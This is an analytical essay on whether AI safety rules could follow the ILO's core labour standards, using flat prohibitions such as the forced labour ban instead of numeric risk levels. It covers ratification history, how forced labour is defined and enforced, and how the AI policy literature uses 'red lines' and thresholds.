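# Core labour standards as a model for AI safety rules: qualitative prohibitions or numeric levels

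## What a qualitative floor is, and how it differs from a numeric standard

Core labour standards are a short list of rights at work that the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, treats as binding on every member state, rich or poor. The list includes freedom from forced labour but not a minimum wage. Norway and Malawi can both obey a ban on forced labour, because it prohibits the same thing in each country. They could hardly share a minimum wage, because one high enough to protect workers in Oslo would put most employers in Lilongwe out of business.

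Governments, companies and campaigners are arguing over rules for advanced AI systems, especially rules to prevent the worst outcomes, such as a system helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. Developers also differ widely in resources. A few companies train the most capable models and employ large safety teams, while many others have a handful of staff and build smaller models or adapt somebody else's. There is no agreed measure of how safe an AI system is, let alone an agreed level. So it would be useful to know whether the law could forbid some practices to every AI developer, as it forbids forced labour, without first settling how safe a system must be.

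The Treaty of Versailles created the ILO in 1919, and the organization had 187 member states when it published *Rules of the game* (2019), a guide to its work. Each member state sends four delegates, each with one vote, to the yearly International Labour Conference: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. A treaty, which the ILO calls a convention, needs two-thirds of the votes to pass. Convention No. 193, on gig work, passed in June 2026 by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). A convention binds the states that ratify it, though since 1998 the ILO has held that membership alone commits a state to the principles behind the core rights. Ratifying states report on what they have done every three years for the most important conventions and every six for most others. The twenty jurists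 on the Committee of Experts read these reports and publish observations. A second committee, of government, employer and worker delegates, takes up about two dozen of these cases a year. Unions and employers can also complain to a Committee on Freedom of Association, even about a state that has not ratified the conventions on that subject. These bodies say whether a state has fallen short and recommend what it should do.

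### Three kinds of rule

A qualitative prohibition, such as "No smoking on board", forbids a kind of conduct or outcome without specifying a measured amount. A numeric performance level requires a measured result, such as tap water containing no more than a set number of micrograms of lead per litre. A process duty requires a step but not a particular result. For example, a school that must hold fire drills complies by holding them, even if pupils later die in a fire.

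The ILO has used all three. Its Forced Labour Convention of 1930 is a prohibition, which Blanpain, Bisom-Rapp and colleagues (2012), in *The International Labour Organization and International Labor Standards*, treat as an exception for its time. Most conventions between the wars were technical and prescriptive, and one of the earliest fixed an eight-hour day and a 48-hour week. For wages, the ILO prescribed a process. Its *C131 Minimum Wage Fixing Convention, 1970* requires ratifying states to create or maintain machinery for fixing minimum wages and adjusting them from time to time. Those who operate it must weigh the needs of workers and their families, including the cost of living, against economic factors such as productivity and the wish to keep employment high. The convention names no amount, and according to the ILO's guide, states should arrive at rates "appropriate to their level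 of economic development".

Numeric standards, like prohibitions, can sometimes apply to rich and poor countries alike. An hour is as long in Malawi as in Norway, and the ILO was willing to write a number of hours into a treaty for both. A common wage is harder to set because the two countries don't share an idea of what wage is affordable. Prohibitions also take resources to enforce. A state that bans forced labour has to find the employers who use it, which takes inspectors and courts, and poor states have fewer of both. But a poor state can still accept the same prohibition as a rich one, without anyone having to scale the wording to its income.

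The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, sorts ILO conventions roughly along these lines, separating core rights from "substantive standards" on wages, hours and holidays. The match is imperfect because its core list includes a minimum age for employment, which is a numeric standard.

A floor is a minimum that applies to everyone and leaves everything above it to each country or developer. The ILO's conventions are floors because Article 19(8) of its constitution, quoted in *What are the international instruments of the ILO?*, provides that no convention displaces a law, custom or agreement that treats workers better. Floors can be numeric, like a national minimum wage. A qualitative floor consists of prohibitions and similar rights with no amount attached. The gig work convention contains a qualitative floor, since Human Rights Watch points out that the core rights hold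 for platform workers whether or not the law classes them as employees.

### Precision is a different matter

Lawyers draw a similar distinction between rules and standards, using "standard" to mean an open test such as "drive at a reasonable speed", not an ILO convention. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) argued that they differ in timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or agency gives a standard its content afterwards, when it judges what somebody did. Kaplow treated the law's level of detail as a separate feature, and did so again in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012).

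Neither feature is the same as containing a number. "No smoking on board" is as precise as a speed limit, and a passenger knows in advance what it forbids. A rule can also contain a number and still be unclear. Suppose a law required every AI developer to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below one in a million. Until somebody settles how to estimate that chance, no developer can tell whether it complies, and whoever judges the estimates will later decide what the law requires in practice.

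Proposed AI prohibitions vary in the same way, with no numbers involved. The September 2025 essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, published on OECD.AI (the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), compares two of them. It describes "power-seeking" as hard to define, because a system that acquires more computing power may only be doing the job its user gave it. It suggests using either a tighter description (an action that leaves the system with a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future) or a list of special cases. It describes self-replication as easier to define, because a system takes identifiable actions when it copies or improves itself without human approval.

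That seems right about copying but too hopeful about self-improvement. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) summarises a December 2025 meeting in London where experts discussed such prohibitions. They pointed out that developers already use AI systems to train other AI systems, and concluded that self-improvement is continuous and that any limit on it will look arbitrary. When conduct varies by degree, someone has to decide where the limit falls, whether it is written in words or numbers.

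The timing of that choice also matters. Kaplow argued that people's conduct is more likely to reflect rules announced beforehand than standards whose content is settled only after they act. The ILO can leave a good deal to be settled afterwards, because what its committees say about one country this year can guide the others next year. A ban on AI practices that might kill very large numbers of people leaves less room for learning from cases, because the first case could be the catastrophe.

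### Four places where a number can enter

Whether a rule is a qualitative floor or a numeric standard depends on where numbers appear in it. A flat prohibition may still contain a figure, and a law full of figures may set no level of safety.

A rule may use a number to define who it covers. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations in training to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A US executive order, since rescinded, used 10^26 (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). Developers above such a threshold have duties that smaller developers do not, much as employers do under a statute that exempts firms with fewer than ten workers. Exceeding the threshold does not itself break a rule.

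A number may instead define which harms a prohibition covers. In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, proposed that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". A drafter could have used a sum of money in place of "serious". The rule would still be a prohibition, but it would have a clearer boundary and would leave smaller losses to other laws.

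A number may also state the required result, such as a wage, a 48-hour week or a maximum probability of an accident. A number sets a level of performance only when it is used this way, and core labour standards mostly do not include numbers of this kind.

A number can also enter a qualitative prohibition through the evidence required to apply it. No developer can show that a system will never copy itself without human approval, so a regulator who bans such systems and wants proof before release has to decide how much certainty is enough. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* compares this with nuclear power, where an operator must prove an extraordinarily low probability of failure before the plant may run. The burden of proof can also fall on those who want action against a harm. In The Future Society's account of the London meeting, several participants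 objected that companies want "quantifiable evidence" of psychological harm before anyone acts, and that some harms might then never be addressed.

The same figure can be the result a law requires or the evidence it requires under a ban, so the two are easy to confuse. They differ in what counts as a breach. Suppose the figure is a risk of one in a million a year. If it is the required result, a developer who kept the risk below it obeyed the law even if the disaster happened. If it is the evidence required under a ban on self-copying, a developer who met it was entitled to release the system but still broke the ban if the system later copied itself.

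That difference matters a good deal for ordinary offences but much less for irreversible harm, since punishment may come too late to be useful. The OECD.AI essay argues that penalties cannot deter behaviour that ends in irreversible loss of human control, and therefore asks for proof in advance. But compliance then depends mostly on the figure, and the flat ban starts to operate like a numeric performance level. Forced labour raises this difficulty far less, because an inspector can find it after it has begun and the state can still end it, though not undo what the victims have suffered. The essay also holds that the level of safety should depend on what humanity needs for its protection, not on what developers can achieve. The ILO's wage machinery rests on the opposite principle, since one factor in setting wages is what an economy can bear.

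### Thresholds and red lines

Writers on AI policy mostly discuss these matters using the language of thresholds. Schuett and colleagues had to define their terms before surveying 166 experts in 2024, and their definitions are a fair guide to usage.

| Term | What defines it | Where a number enters | What follows at the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The amount of computation used to train a model | Who is covered | Duties begin, such as further testing |
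| Capability threshold | What a model can do | Often nowhere; sometimes a test score | The developer needs stronger safeguards |
| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of harm | The result required | The developer examines the system further, reduces the risk or holds the system back |
| Red line | Something unacceptable whatever the safeguards | Often nowhere | The developer or user must stop |

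Capability thresholds and red lines can describe the same ability, such as giving a novice real help with a pathogen. A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold may continue if it adds adequate protection, such as tighter security around the model, but no protection is enough to permit continuing past a red line. Some practitioners, however, use "capability threshold" for the ability alone and treat the safeguards as a separate response.

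"Red line" is the least settled of the four terms, and Schuett and colleagues warn that it has no universally accepted definition. People disagree first about whether a red line forbids a use, a behaviour or a capability. For biological weapons, a ban on the use means that nobody may employ an AI system to make one. A ban on the behaviour means that the developer must build a system that refuses to help, even when a skilled user tries to trick it. A ban on the capability means that the developer may not have a system that could help at all, however reliably it refuses. The survey used the capability version. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) covers uses and behaviours, and The Future Society includes all three. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) focuses instead on systems and uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights.

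These versions bind different people. A ban on uses most resembles the ban on forced labour, because it covers what people do and investigators can look for violations afterwards. Bans on behaviours and capabilities bind whoever designs the system, and checking compliance means testing the system, usually before anyone is harmed.

The other disagreement is whether a red line is a prohibition or a level. Schuett and colleagues treat a red line as one type of threshold, and The Future Society writes of "measurable and enforceable red line thresholds". A government that endorses red lines in general terms could be accepting either a flat ban or a measured limit that negotiators have yet to set.

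## The 1998 ILO Declaration: rights without wage levels

Governments settled on the ILO's core list between 1995 and 1998, during a dispute over trade. Many people in rich countries believed they were losing jobs to exporters who kept costs down by denying workers basic rights, and some wanted trade sanctions. Others suspected that rights would become an excuse to shut out goods from low-wage countries. The list sets no wage level, and the governments that agreed to it promised in writing not to use it against low-wage countries.

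### How governments chose the list

Governments agreed on the first version of the core labour standards at the World Summit for Social Development, a United Nations meeting in Copenhagen in March 1995. They backed freedom of association and collective bargaining and opposed forced labour, child labour and discrimination at work. They also called on states that had not ratified the ILO's conventions on these subjects to respect the principles in them.

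The OECD, whose members were mostly rich countries, was already studying the question for its ministers. Its 1996 report, *Trade and Labour Standards*, used almost the same list, except on child labour. The OECD listed only exploitative forms, such as bonded labour and work that puts a child's health at serious risk, because it thought that much of the work children do in rural societies raises no question of human rights. The report mentioned an economist's proposal to add a right to be warned of dangerous conditions but did not adopt it. The ILO did not make a safe and healthy workplace part of the core until 2022.

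In December 1996, at the first ministerial conference of the World Trade Organization (WTO), trade ministers renewed their commitment to core labour standards but named the ILO as the body to deal with them (*Singapore Ministerial Declaration*, 1996, paragraph 4). The choice affected enforcement, because a country that wins a WTO dispute can get permission to retaliate with tariffs, while the ILO relies on persuasion and technical help. The ministers also agreed that the comparative advantage of countries, particularly poorer ones with low wages, "must in no way be put into question". A country has a comparative advantage in whatever it can produce relatively cheaply. For many poor countries that means clothing and other labour-intensive goods, so a common minimum wage would have threatened their advantage.

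The International Labour Conference adopted the ILO's *Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work* (1998) eighteen months later, by 273 votes to none with 43 abstentions. In paragraph 5 the delegates ruled out using labour standards for protectionist purposes and extended the Singapore promise to every country, whose comparative advantage "should in no way be called into question". Poor countries probably wanted to protect the advantage they got from low wages, which the Singapore text mentions. Read literally, the clause would also protect an exporter whose advantage came from forced labour, but the delegates can hardly have meant that, since paragraph 2 commits every member to eliminating forced labour. Small AI developers would have reason to ask for a similar promise that a list of prohibited practices won't grow into a testing regime that only their largest competitors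 can afford.

### An obligation that comes with membership

By October 1995, only 65 states, well under half the ILO's members, had ratified all five conventions that the OECD considered the best guide to the core labour rights.

The delegates got round this in 1998 by relying on principles that every member had already accepted. A state that joins the ILO accepts the principles in its constitution, including those of the 1944 Declaration of Philadelphia. The fundamental conventions turn these principles into specific rights and duties. Under paragraph 2, all members therefore have an obligation "arising from the very fact of membership" to respect, promote and realise the principles in good faith, even if they have not ratified the conventions, whose detailed articles bind only the members that ratify them.

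Paragraph 2 of the Declaration treats rich and poor states alike. Under paragraph 1, members have undertaken to pursue the ILO's overall objectives "to the best of their resources" and in line with their circumstances. Paragraph 2 contains no such allowance. A poor government can cite lack of money to explain a meagre pension scheme, but not to reject the principle against forced labour. The duty to "promote" and "realize" the principles does give it some time.

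The legal basis is weaker for some rights than for others. The ban on forced labour looks most like a universal floor, but the ILO's founding documents support it least directly. *Governance through Promotion and Persuasion* (2008), an article in the *German Law Journal*, points out that neither the constitution's preamble nor the Declaration of Philadelphia mentions forced labour explicitly, so lawyers have to derive the principle from broader values such as dignity and equal opportunity.

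The follow-up to the Declaration consists mostly of reporting, and the Declaration gives no one the power to penalise a state. States report each year on the fundamental conventions they haven't ratified, and the ILO's director-general began publishing global reports on the principles. These reports help the ILO decide where to send technical assistance, which paragraph 3 of the Declaration obliges it to provide. For example, the ILO's Special Action Programme on Forced Labour grew out of the first global report on that subject.

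States found the principles much easier to accept than the details. When the ILO asked governments in the mid-1990s why they had not ratified the main conventions, none of those that replied disagreed with the principles behind the five on the OECD's list. The United States objected that the 1930 forced labour convention conflicted with its practice of contracting out prisons. Canada considered the same convention irrelevant because it seemed to be aimed at colonies. India argued that Western concepts had shaped the two conventions on unions. Three United Nations treaties contain the core rights in shorter and more general form. At the end of 1994, 123 countries had ratified all three, compared with 62 for the five ILO conventions.

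Agreement on principles has some value, since the ILO could build on it. But the ILO's method depended on nearly every state already being a member, and on a constitution from which the principles could plausibly follow. AI developers belong to no comparable organization, so their governments would have to create the obligation some other way.

### Why wages and hours stayed out

The OECD gave two reasons for leaving working-time rules and minimum wage laws out of the core standards. It argued that the core standards embody basic human rights and that these rules and laws do not. It also argued that the core standards are "framework conditions", without which other labour standards mean little.

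The documents the OECD relied on contradict the claim about human rights, because they treat working hours and pay as human rights matters. The OECD traced the core standards to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Article 23 of that declaration gives every worker a right to pay that supports a dignified life, and Article 24 gives everyone a right to rest, including a reasonable limit on working hours. The 1966 covenant on economic and social rights, which the OECD also cited, covers both subjects.

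The texts contain no figures. A right to reasonable hours or just pay still requires somebody to choose an amount, and the sensible choice depends partly on what a country can afford. Condemning forced labour requires no such choice. This difference would have been a better argument for the OECD's list than the one it gave, though it works less well for pay discrimination, where somebody has to judge which jobs are of equal value.

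According to the argument about framework conditions, a law on working time does little for workers who must accept whatever terms their employer lays down. If workers can organise, refuse work and bargain, they can seek better terms, and those terms can rise as the economy grows. The same idea appears in the preamble to the 1998 Declaration, where the core rights enable people to claim "their fair share of the wealth which they have helped to generate". Later writers call the core rights "enabling rights". On this view, the ILO can leave out wage levels because it protects workers' ability to negotiate their own wages.

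This describes freedom of association and collective bargaining well. It also covers forced labour, since a worker who cannot leave has little bargaining power. It fits child labour badly, because a child kept out of a carpet factory gains health and schooling rather than bargaining power. Many adults also work on family plots or in small informal businesses, where they may have no employer to bargain with or no practical way to organise.

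The OECD's own figures also make it harder to believe that bargaining rights will lead to the wages that the ILO declined to set. During the 1980s, real wages grew at similar rates in countries with strong association rights and in countries with weak ones. They grew faster in China, Indonesia and Kuwait, where such rights hardly existed, than in most of the OECD. Where countries improved these rights, the OECD found no sign that wages then grew faster. It used these results to reassure exporters that unions would not price them out of the market.

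Growth rates are a crude test, because a country that is catching up economically can raise wages quickly under almost any labour law. Individual cases are also evidence against the OECD's argument. After South Korea loosened its restrictions on unions in 1987, pay rose faster than average in manufacturing, where unions were strongest, though a chronic labour shortage probably helped. The argument still has some merit, but the OECD did little to demonstrate it.

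AI prohibitions have no obvious equivalent of enabling rights. A ban on helping people make biological weapons may save many lives, but it doesn't enable anyone to negotiate better safety in other respects. Legal protection for employees who report dangers would come closer, since it would give them some way to press for more safety than the law requires.

### Figures inside and outside the core

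The absence of figures does not distinguish the core conventions from the others. The Minimum Age Convention of 1973 is a core convention and sets a general minimum age of 15. The Minimum Wage Fixing Convention of 1970 names no amount but is outside the core, as is the Hours of Work (Industry) Convention of 1919, which sets an eight-hour day and a 48-hour week.

The hours convention did not apply its standard limits to every country. Article 9 allowed Japan a general limit of 57 hours a week, Article 10 allowed British India 60, and Article 11 exempted China, Persia and Siam. The ILO adjusted the number for countries at different stages of industrial development, but it did not write a milder ban on forced labour for poor members into the 1998 Declaration.

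The wage convention sets no figure, but it has only fifty-odd ratifications, as does the hours convention. A government that ratifies the wage convention must still consult employers and unions and enforce the rates that result.

Child labour offers a closer comparison. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects children from economic exploitation and requires states to set a minimum working age, but lets them choose the age. At the end of 1994 it had 168 ratifications, against 46 for the ILO convention that specifies one. The specified age is not the only possible reason for the gap. The UN treaty covers much more than work, and several governments had other objections to the ILO convention, including that it did not effectively protect children from exploitation. By June 2008 the ILO convention had 150 ratifications, so the specified age was at most an obstacle that many states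 later overcame.

The gig work convention of June 2026 shows that the ILO still avoids setting pay itself. According to DLA Piper's *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy*, states must ensure that platform workers receive their pay on time, with clear information about how the platform calculated it and what it deducted. OnLabor's *Making Gig Work Pay* explains that under Article 10(2), employees must also earn at least the minimum wage that already applies to them, not counting tips, and receive compensation for expenses.

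OnLabor notes that the minimum wage guarantee in Article 10(2) is the convention's only provision that applies solely to employees. A self-employed courier has the core rights but not this guarantee. This is why platforms and unions fight over who counts as an employee, and why, as Human Rights Watch reports, governments must take measures to classify workers correctly. Classification must be based mainly on how they work and how they are paid.

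### What the core rights cost exporters

The promise to low-wage countries would mean little if the core rights made their exports more expensive. The OECD tried to find out whether the rights had this effect.

Its staff used ILO reports and other sources to judge how freely workers could form unions in 75 countries, which together accounted for almost all world trade. They sorted the countries into four groups. The top group contained every OECD member except Mexico and Turkey, along with a few other countries such as Barbados and Israel. The bottom group contained seven countries where free unions practically did not exist, including China, Egypt and Iran. The staff then compared how the groups' shares of world exports changed between 1980 and the early 1990s, and found that the changes had little relationship with union rights. National income mattered more, and poorer countries tended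 to gain market share.

They also looked at American imports of textiles, where many people expected low standards to have the strongest effect. They calculated average prices for 39 products from 28 countries, by dividing the value of the imports by their volume. Four of the countries were rich exporters with strong union rights, and the other 24 were developing countries with incomes below $1,600 a head. Textiles from the rich countries cost much more but still held a large share of the American market. Among the developing countries, prices were fairly uniform even though union rights varied widely. (The January draft's summary attributes this result to child labour standards, but the analysis behind it measured association rights.)

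The study has serious limits, and the OECD acknowledged most of them. It had usable data on only two of the core standards, freedom of association and collective bargaining. Its evidence on forced labour, child labour and discrimination was mostly anecdotal. The textile comparison can't separate the effects of cheap labour from those of differences in quality or design. The export comparison relies on the staff's judgement to sort countries into four groups, and many other things affect a country's market share.

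Some governments evidently thought that core rights put them at a disadvantage. Bangladesh and Pakistan banned unions in their export-processing zones, which are areas with special customs rules for exporters. Turkey withheld the right to strike for a zone's first ten years. The OECD replied that any gains from such policies would be short-lived, and concluded, too strongly, that poor countries' fears about core standards had no economic rationale. Its results give reason to doubt that union rights cause large export losses, but they hardly bear on forced labour, the prohibition most relevant to the AI case.

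Four years later, the OECD's *International Trade and Core Labour Standards* (2000) judged the earlier findings "largely valid". It discounted a few newer studies that had linked higher standards to weaker trade, because they measured labour standards in general rather than core standards specifically.

That reply does not fit all the research. In *International Trade and Core Labour Standards*, a literature review written as background for the update, the economist Drusilla Brown (2000) described a 1997 study by Mah of 45 developing countries. It found that those that had ratified core conventions, especially the one on discrimination, exported a smaller share of their output. Brown made a better objection to this result, which is that Mah controlled only for the real interest rate, so he couldn't tell whether labour rights or some other difference between the countries was responsible.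 He also measured whether a country had ratified a convention, which may be a poor guide to how its employers behave.

Brown had more confidence in a 1996 study by Dani Rodrik, who controlled for population relative to land and for schooling. Rodrik asked what determined the share of textiles and clothing in a country's exports. Most of his measures of labour standards had no statistically significant effect, except that countries with a longer legal working week had a stronger advantage in textiles. This gives some support for separating the core from numeric standards, because the measure that clearly affected trade was a number of hours. But when Rodrik analysed richer and poorer countries separately, child labour, which the core standards cover, also became significant in some versions.

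Later work casts some doubt on the OECD's conclusion. Matthias Busse, in *Do Labor Standards Affect Comparative Advantage in Developing Countries?* (2002), found that child labour and weak union rights were associated with a stronger comparative advantage in labour-intensive goods, while discrimination against women was associated with a weaker one. Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati, in *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (2013), found that countries tended to lower their standards when other countries did, more by weakening enforcement than by changing laws. If they are right, a prohibition can remain law while competition weakens its enforcement. AI companies under pressure to release models quickly could likewise accept a flat ban but check compliance with it less carefully.

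### Are the principles too vague?

The sharpest criticism of the Declaration came from Philip Alston, a human rights lawyer at New York University. In *"Core Labour Standards" and the Transformation of the International Labour Rights Regime* (2006, first published in 2004), he argued that the ILO had replaced rights with principles. He considered these principles "effectively undefined" because the Declaration separates them from the detailed standards in the conventions. He also objected that implementation was voluntary, and that the ILO seemed willing merely to promote principles it should have enforced.

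Alston also worried about who would interpret the principles outside the ILO. By 2000 the United States and the European Community had tied some tariff preferences to labour rights, and many large companies mentioned those rights in their codes of conduct. The United States had ratified only one of the five main conventions when the OECD made its count. A government in that position can judge a trading partner on freedom of association without accepting the ILO's detailed account of what that freedom requires. Alston wanted the ILO to tie the principles firmly to its own standards and to monitor how governments used them in trade arrangements.

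He also worried that a short list would create a hierarchy, with wages, hours and social security at the bottom. The OECD had already described the core conventions as "first-level" and those on pay and working conditions as "second-level", while admitting that the ILO drew no such distinction.

Two replies appeared in 2005. In *Core Labour Rights – The True Story*, Brian Langille, a Canadian labour lawyer, defended the core as a principled selection. He argued that the core rights protect the process by which workers pursue everything else, so putting them first does not demote wages or hours. He also thought that critics were comparing the Declaration with a treaty system that had never worked as well as they implied. There is evidence for this in *Governance through Promotion and Persuasion*, which records that none of the 17 conventions the ILO adopted in the 1980s had gained more than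 73 ratifications by the time William Simpson reviewed the system in 2004.

Francis Maupain, a former legal adviser to the ILO, replied in *Revitalization Not Retreat* that the Declaration had not created a hierarchy among standards. He argued that it extended the ILO's reach to states that had not ratified the conventions, without weakening existing duties.

Maupain's side has the stronger textual argument on vagueness. Paragraph 2 refers to principles concerning the rights "which are the subject of those Conventions", so a reader can consult the conventions to find out what forced labour means. The ILO's 2005 global report used them to define forced labour as work that someone does involuntarily and under threat of a penalty, and drew on the supervisory bodies' earlier opinions for the details. But that defence depends on decades of conventions and case reports. A new list of AI prohibitions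 would have nothing similar to define a phrase such as "loss of human control", so Alston's objection would apply to it much more strongly.

The ratification figures also support the defenders. Ratifications rose for every one of the conventions, when they should have stalled if states had used the Declaration as an easy substitute. The earlier figures are the OECD's, from the end of 1994 or October 1995. The later ones come from *Governance through Promotion and Persuasion* and date from when the ILO had 181 members.

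| Convention | Ratifications, 1994–95 | Ratifications, June 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced labour (No. 29) | 137 | 172 |
| Abolition of forced labour (No. 105) | 115 | 167 |
| Freedom of association (No. 87) | 113 | 148 |
| Right to organise and bargain (No. 98) | 125 | 158 |
| Equal pay (No. 100) | 123 | 164 |
| Discrimination (No. 111) | 119 | 166 |
| Minimum age (No. 138) | 46 | 150 |
| Worst forms of child labour (No. 182) | adopted in 1999 | 165 |

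Every ILO member had ratified the convention on the worst forms of child labour by 2020. Countries have been slower to ratify Convention No. 87, on freedom of association. By 2024, 158 had done so, but China, India and the United States had not.

It's hard to say how much of this the Declaration caused, since governments at Copenhagen had already called for ratification three years before it. Ratifying a convention is also much easier than obeying it. The OECD used the Committee of Experts' published observations to examine 69 countries that had ratified both conventions on union rights, and found no sign of substantial overall progress in reducing violations. It looked at the late 1990s, which is too early to judge the Declaration itself, but these countries were already bound by the detailed standards that Alston wanted the principles to rest on.

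## Forced labour: how a ban without numbers is applied

Almost every ILO member has ratified the Forced Labour Convention of 1930, which defines forced labour without numbers. Inspectors, courts and ILO committees have therefore needed other ways to tell forced labour from a merely bad job. They have become fairly good at this, but getting governments and employers to obey the ban has been much harder.

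### The definition and its exceptions

Article 2 of the ILO's *International Labor Convention (No. 29) Concerning Forced or Compulsory Labour* (1930) defines forced labour as "work or service" that someone exacts from a person "under the menace of any penalty" and for which the person "has not offered himself voluntarily".

The ILO's *Combating forced labour* (2025), a handbook for employers, gives the current reading of each phrase. "Work or service" means any job in any sector, including informal work, whatever the worker's immigration status. A "menace" can be a threat that nobody carries out, and the target can be a relative or a co-worker. "Voluntarily" requires free and informed consent at the start and freedom to leave at any time. A worker who took a job because a recruiter lied about it did not offer himself voluntarily. A worker who took a job willingly can become a forced labourer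 later if the employer uses threats to keep him there.

Low pay is not part of the definition. Someone who accepts a miserable wage because the district has no other work is not a forced labourer unless somebody also coerces them. The definition leaves out a lot of hardship, but if poverty were treated as a menace, the ILO would have to decide how poor a worker must be before their consent stops counting.

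The convention excludes five kinds of compulsory work from the definition. The examples of breaches come from the handbook.

| Excluded work | Conditions | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Military service | The work is purely military | Conscripts build public infrastructure or work on farms |
| Normal civic obligations, such as jury duty | The country is fully self-governing | Citizens must work on projects for economic development |
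| Prison labour | A court has convicted the prisoner, a public authority supervises the work, and nobody hires the prisoner out to a private party | Detainees must work while awaiting trial |
| Emergencies, such as war, flood or famine | The work lasts only as long as the emergency requires | Villagers must build roads because their area has none |
| Minor communal services | The work directly benefits the community, which has a right to a say in whether it is needed | The work is lengthy or keeps people from their ordinary jobs |

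All five exceptions concern work that a state or a community demands. Private employers can't rely on any of them, so the ban is absolute for them.

The ban on forced labour is less strict for governments than for private employers. The military exception is the largest, since a state may compel young people to serve for years and imprison those who refuse. The prison exception depends mostly on procedure, and a government that controls its courts can meet part of it by convicting more people. The civic exception covers "normal" obligations, and a government could make a duty normal by imposing it for long enough. The emergency exception ends when the emergency does, although officials may be slow to notice. The exception for "minor" communal services sets no number of hours, so someone has to judge each case.

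Even so, a government cannot defend forced labour by arguing that the benefits were worth it or that it couldn't afford to pay people. A second convention, No. 105 of 1957, narrows the exceptions by banning compulsory labour for certain purposes in all circumstances, including as a punishment for political views or for striking. A state that ratifies it may not make someone do prison labour for criticising the president, even if a court convicted him. Armed forces would probably seek exemptions from AI prohibitions too, and granting them could exclude some of the most dangerous uses from the ban.

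The 1930 text once contained numeric limits. During a transitional period, authorities could still impose forced labour for public purposes, mainly in colonies. Articles 11 and 12 generally allowed them to take only able-bodied men aged 18 to 45, no more than a quarter of a community's men at one time, and nobody for more than 60 days a year. Forced labour for private companies had to stop as soon as the convention took effect in a country, so no limits on it were needed. The numbers applied only to forced labour that the ILO still tolerated. Its governing body and supervisory committees later accepted that these provisions no longer applied, as the note to the ILO's *C029* (1930) records.

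### From the definition to a finding

An ILO booklet of 2012 lists eleven signs of forced labour for inspectors, police and union officials:

- exploiting a worker's weak position
- making false promises about the job
- locking workers in or guarding them
- cutting them off from other people
- using violence, including sexual violence
- making threats
- keeping passports or other papers
- holding back pay
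- using debt to tie workers to the job
- imposing degrading or dangerous conditions
- demanding too much overtime

An inspector can sometimes identify forced labour from one of the eleven signs, but may need several. The handbook uses the same eleven signs and doesn't weight them. A threshold, such as four signs out of eleven, would be easier to apply, but an employer who locked his workers in and did nothing else on the list would pass.

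Suppose a Nepali man borrows $3,000 from a recruiter to get a construction job abroad that is supposed to pay $500 a month. When he arrives, his employer takes his passport and pays him $250 a month. When he asks to go home, the foreman says he can have the passport back once he has repaid the loan, and threatens to report him to the immigration police if he walks off the site.

An inspector can apply the definition one phrase at a time. Construction is work, and none of the five exceptions covers a private building firm. The man agreed to come, but he relied on a false promise and can't leave now, so he is not working voluntarily. The foreman's threats involving the passport and the police are the menace. The inspector should find forced labour. The $250 wage is evidence that the recruiter deceived him, but it would not matter if he had known about it and been free to leave.

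Now suppose he borrowed from an ordinary bank, knew that the job paid $250, and could collect his passport from the office whenever he liked. The pay is just as low, but this is not forced labour. The difficult cases fall between the two. An employer may keep everyone's passports in a safe, supposedly for security, and perhaps no worker has ever asked for one back. According to the booklet, this counts if workers cannot get their documents on demand and feel they would lose them by leaving. The inspector therefore has to find out what the workers believe, and two inspectors could reach different conclusions.

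The sign for overtime does involve numbers, but the ILO uses national figures and so doesn't have to set its own. As a rule of thumb, the booklet treats overtime as forced labour when employees must work more of it than national law allows, either under threat or to earn the minimum wage. The same working week could therefore be forced labour in one country and lawful in another.

The convention requires states to make forced labour a crime, so national courts decide whether an employer is guilty. The ILO's own procedures deal only with states (Bueno and Landau, 2026, *Enforcing Workers' Rights against State and Corporate Actors in International Law*). Regional human rights courts also draw on the opinions of the ILO's Committee of Experts.

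The text forbids anyone to place convicts at the disposal of companies, but the handbook treats work in privately run prisons as a breach only when it is involuntary, because a prisoner who truly volunteers isn't doing forced labour. The dispute is therefore over whether a prisoner can volunteer, and the Committee of Experts looks for formal consent and for conditions close to those of an ordinary job.

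An AI prohibition would need similar guidance on how to apply it. If a law banned developers from helping anyone build a biological weapon, somebody would have to specify which chatbot answers count as help.

### How widespread the breaches are

The latest global estimate is that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021, or 3.5 in every thousand. The ILO produced it with Walk Free, a human rights group, and the International Organization for Migration. *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2025) describes their methods more fully.

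The estimate for most adults in the private economy relies on household surveys. Interviewers ask about people's work over a set period, and researchers count a case as forced labour only if the work was involuntary and someone used coercion. *Global Facts and Figures on Forced Labour* (2022) defines coercion as a penalty, or the threat of one, that stops a person leaving or otherwise compels them to work. The surveys turn the 1930 definition into two questions, but researchers have to adapt the detailed signs of forced labour to each country.

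Such surveys are poor at counting people whom employers keep out of sight, and are of little use for measuring labour that a state imposes. To estimate state-imposed labour, the researchers relied on documents, including the ILO committees' comments, and arrived at 3.9 million people, or 14% of the total. Data on such labour are limited. According to CTV News' *Sex trade to slavery*, the ILO left it out of its study of the profits from forced labour because it had too little information.

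The previous estimate, in the ILO's *Ending forced labour by 2030* (2018), was almost 25 million for 2016. UN News' *50 million people in modern slavery* (2022) called the increase in forced labour and forced marriage significant, but much of the rise in forced labour reflects population growth. The 2016 rate was about 3.3 people per thousand, so the rate rose only slightly. Labour statisticians also adopted their first common guidelines on measuring forced labour between the two estimates. The figures are therefore better evidence that forced labour is common than that it is growing.

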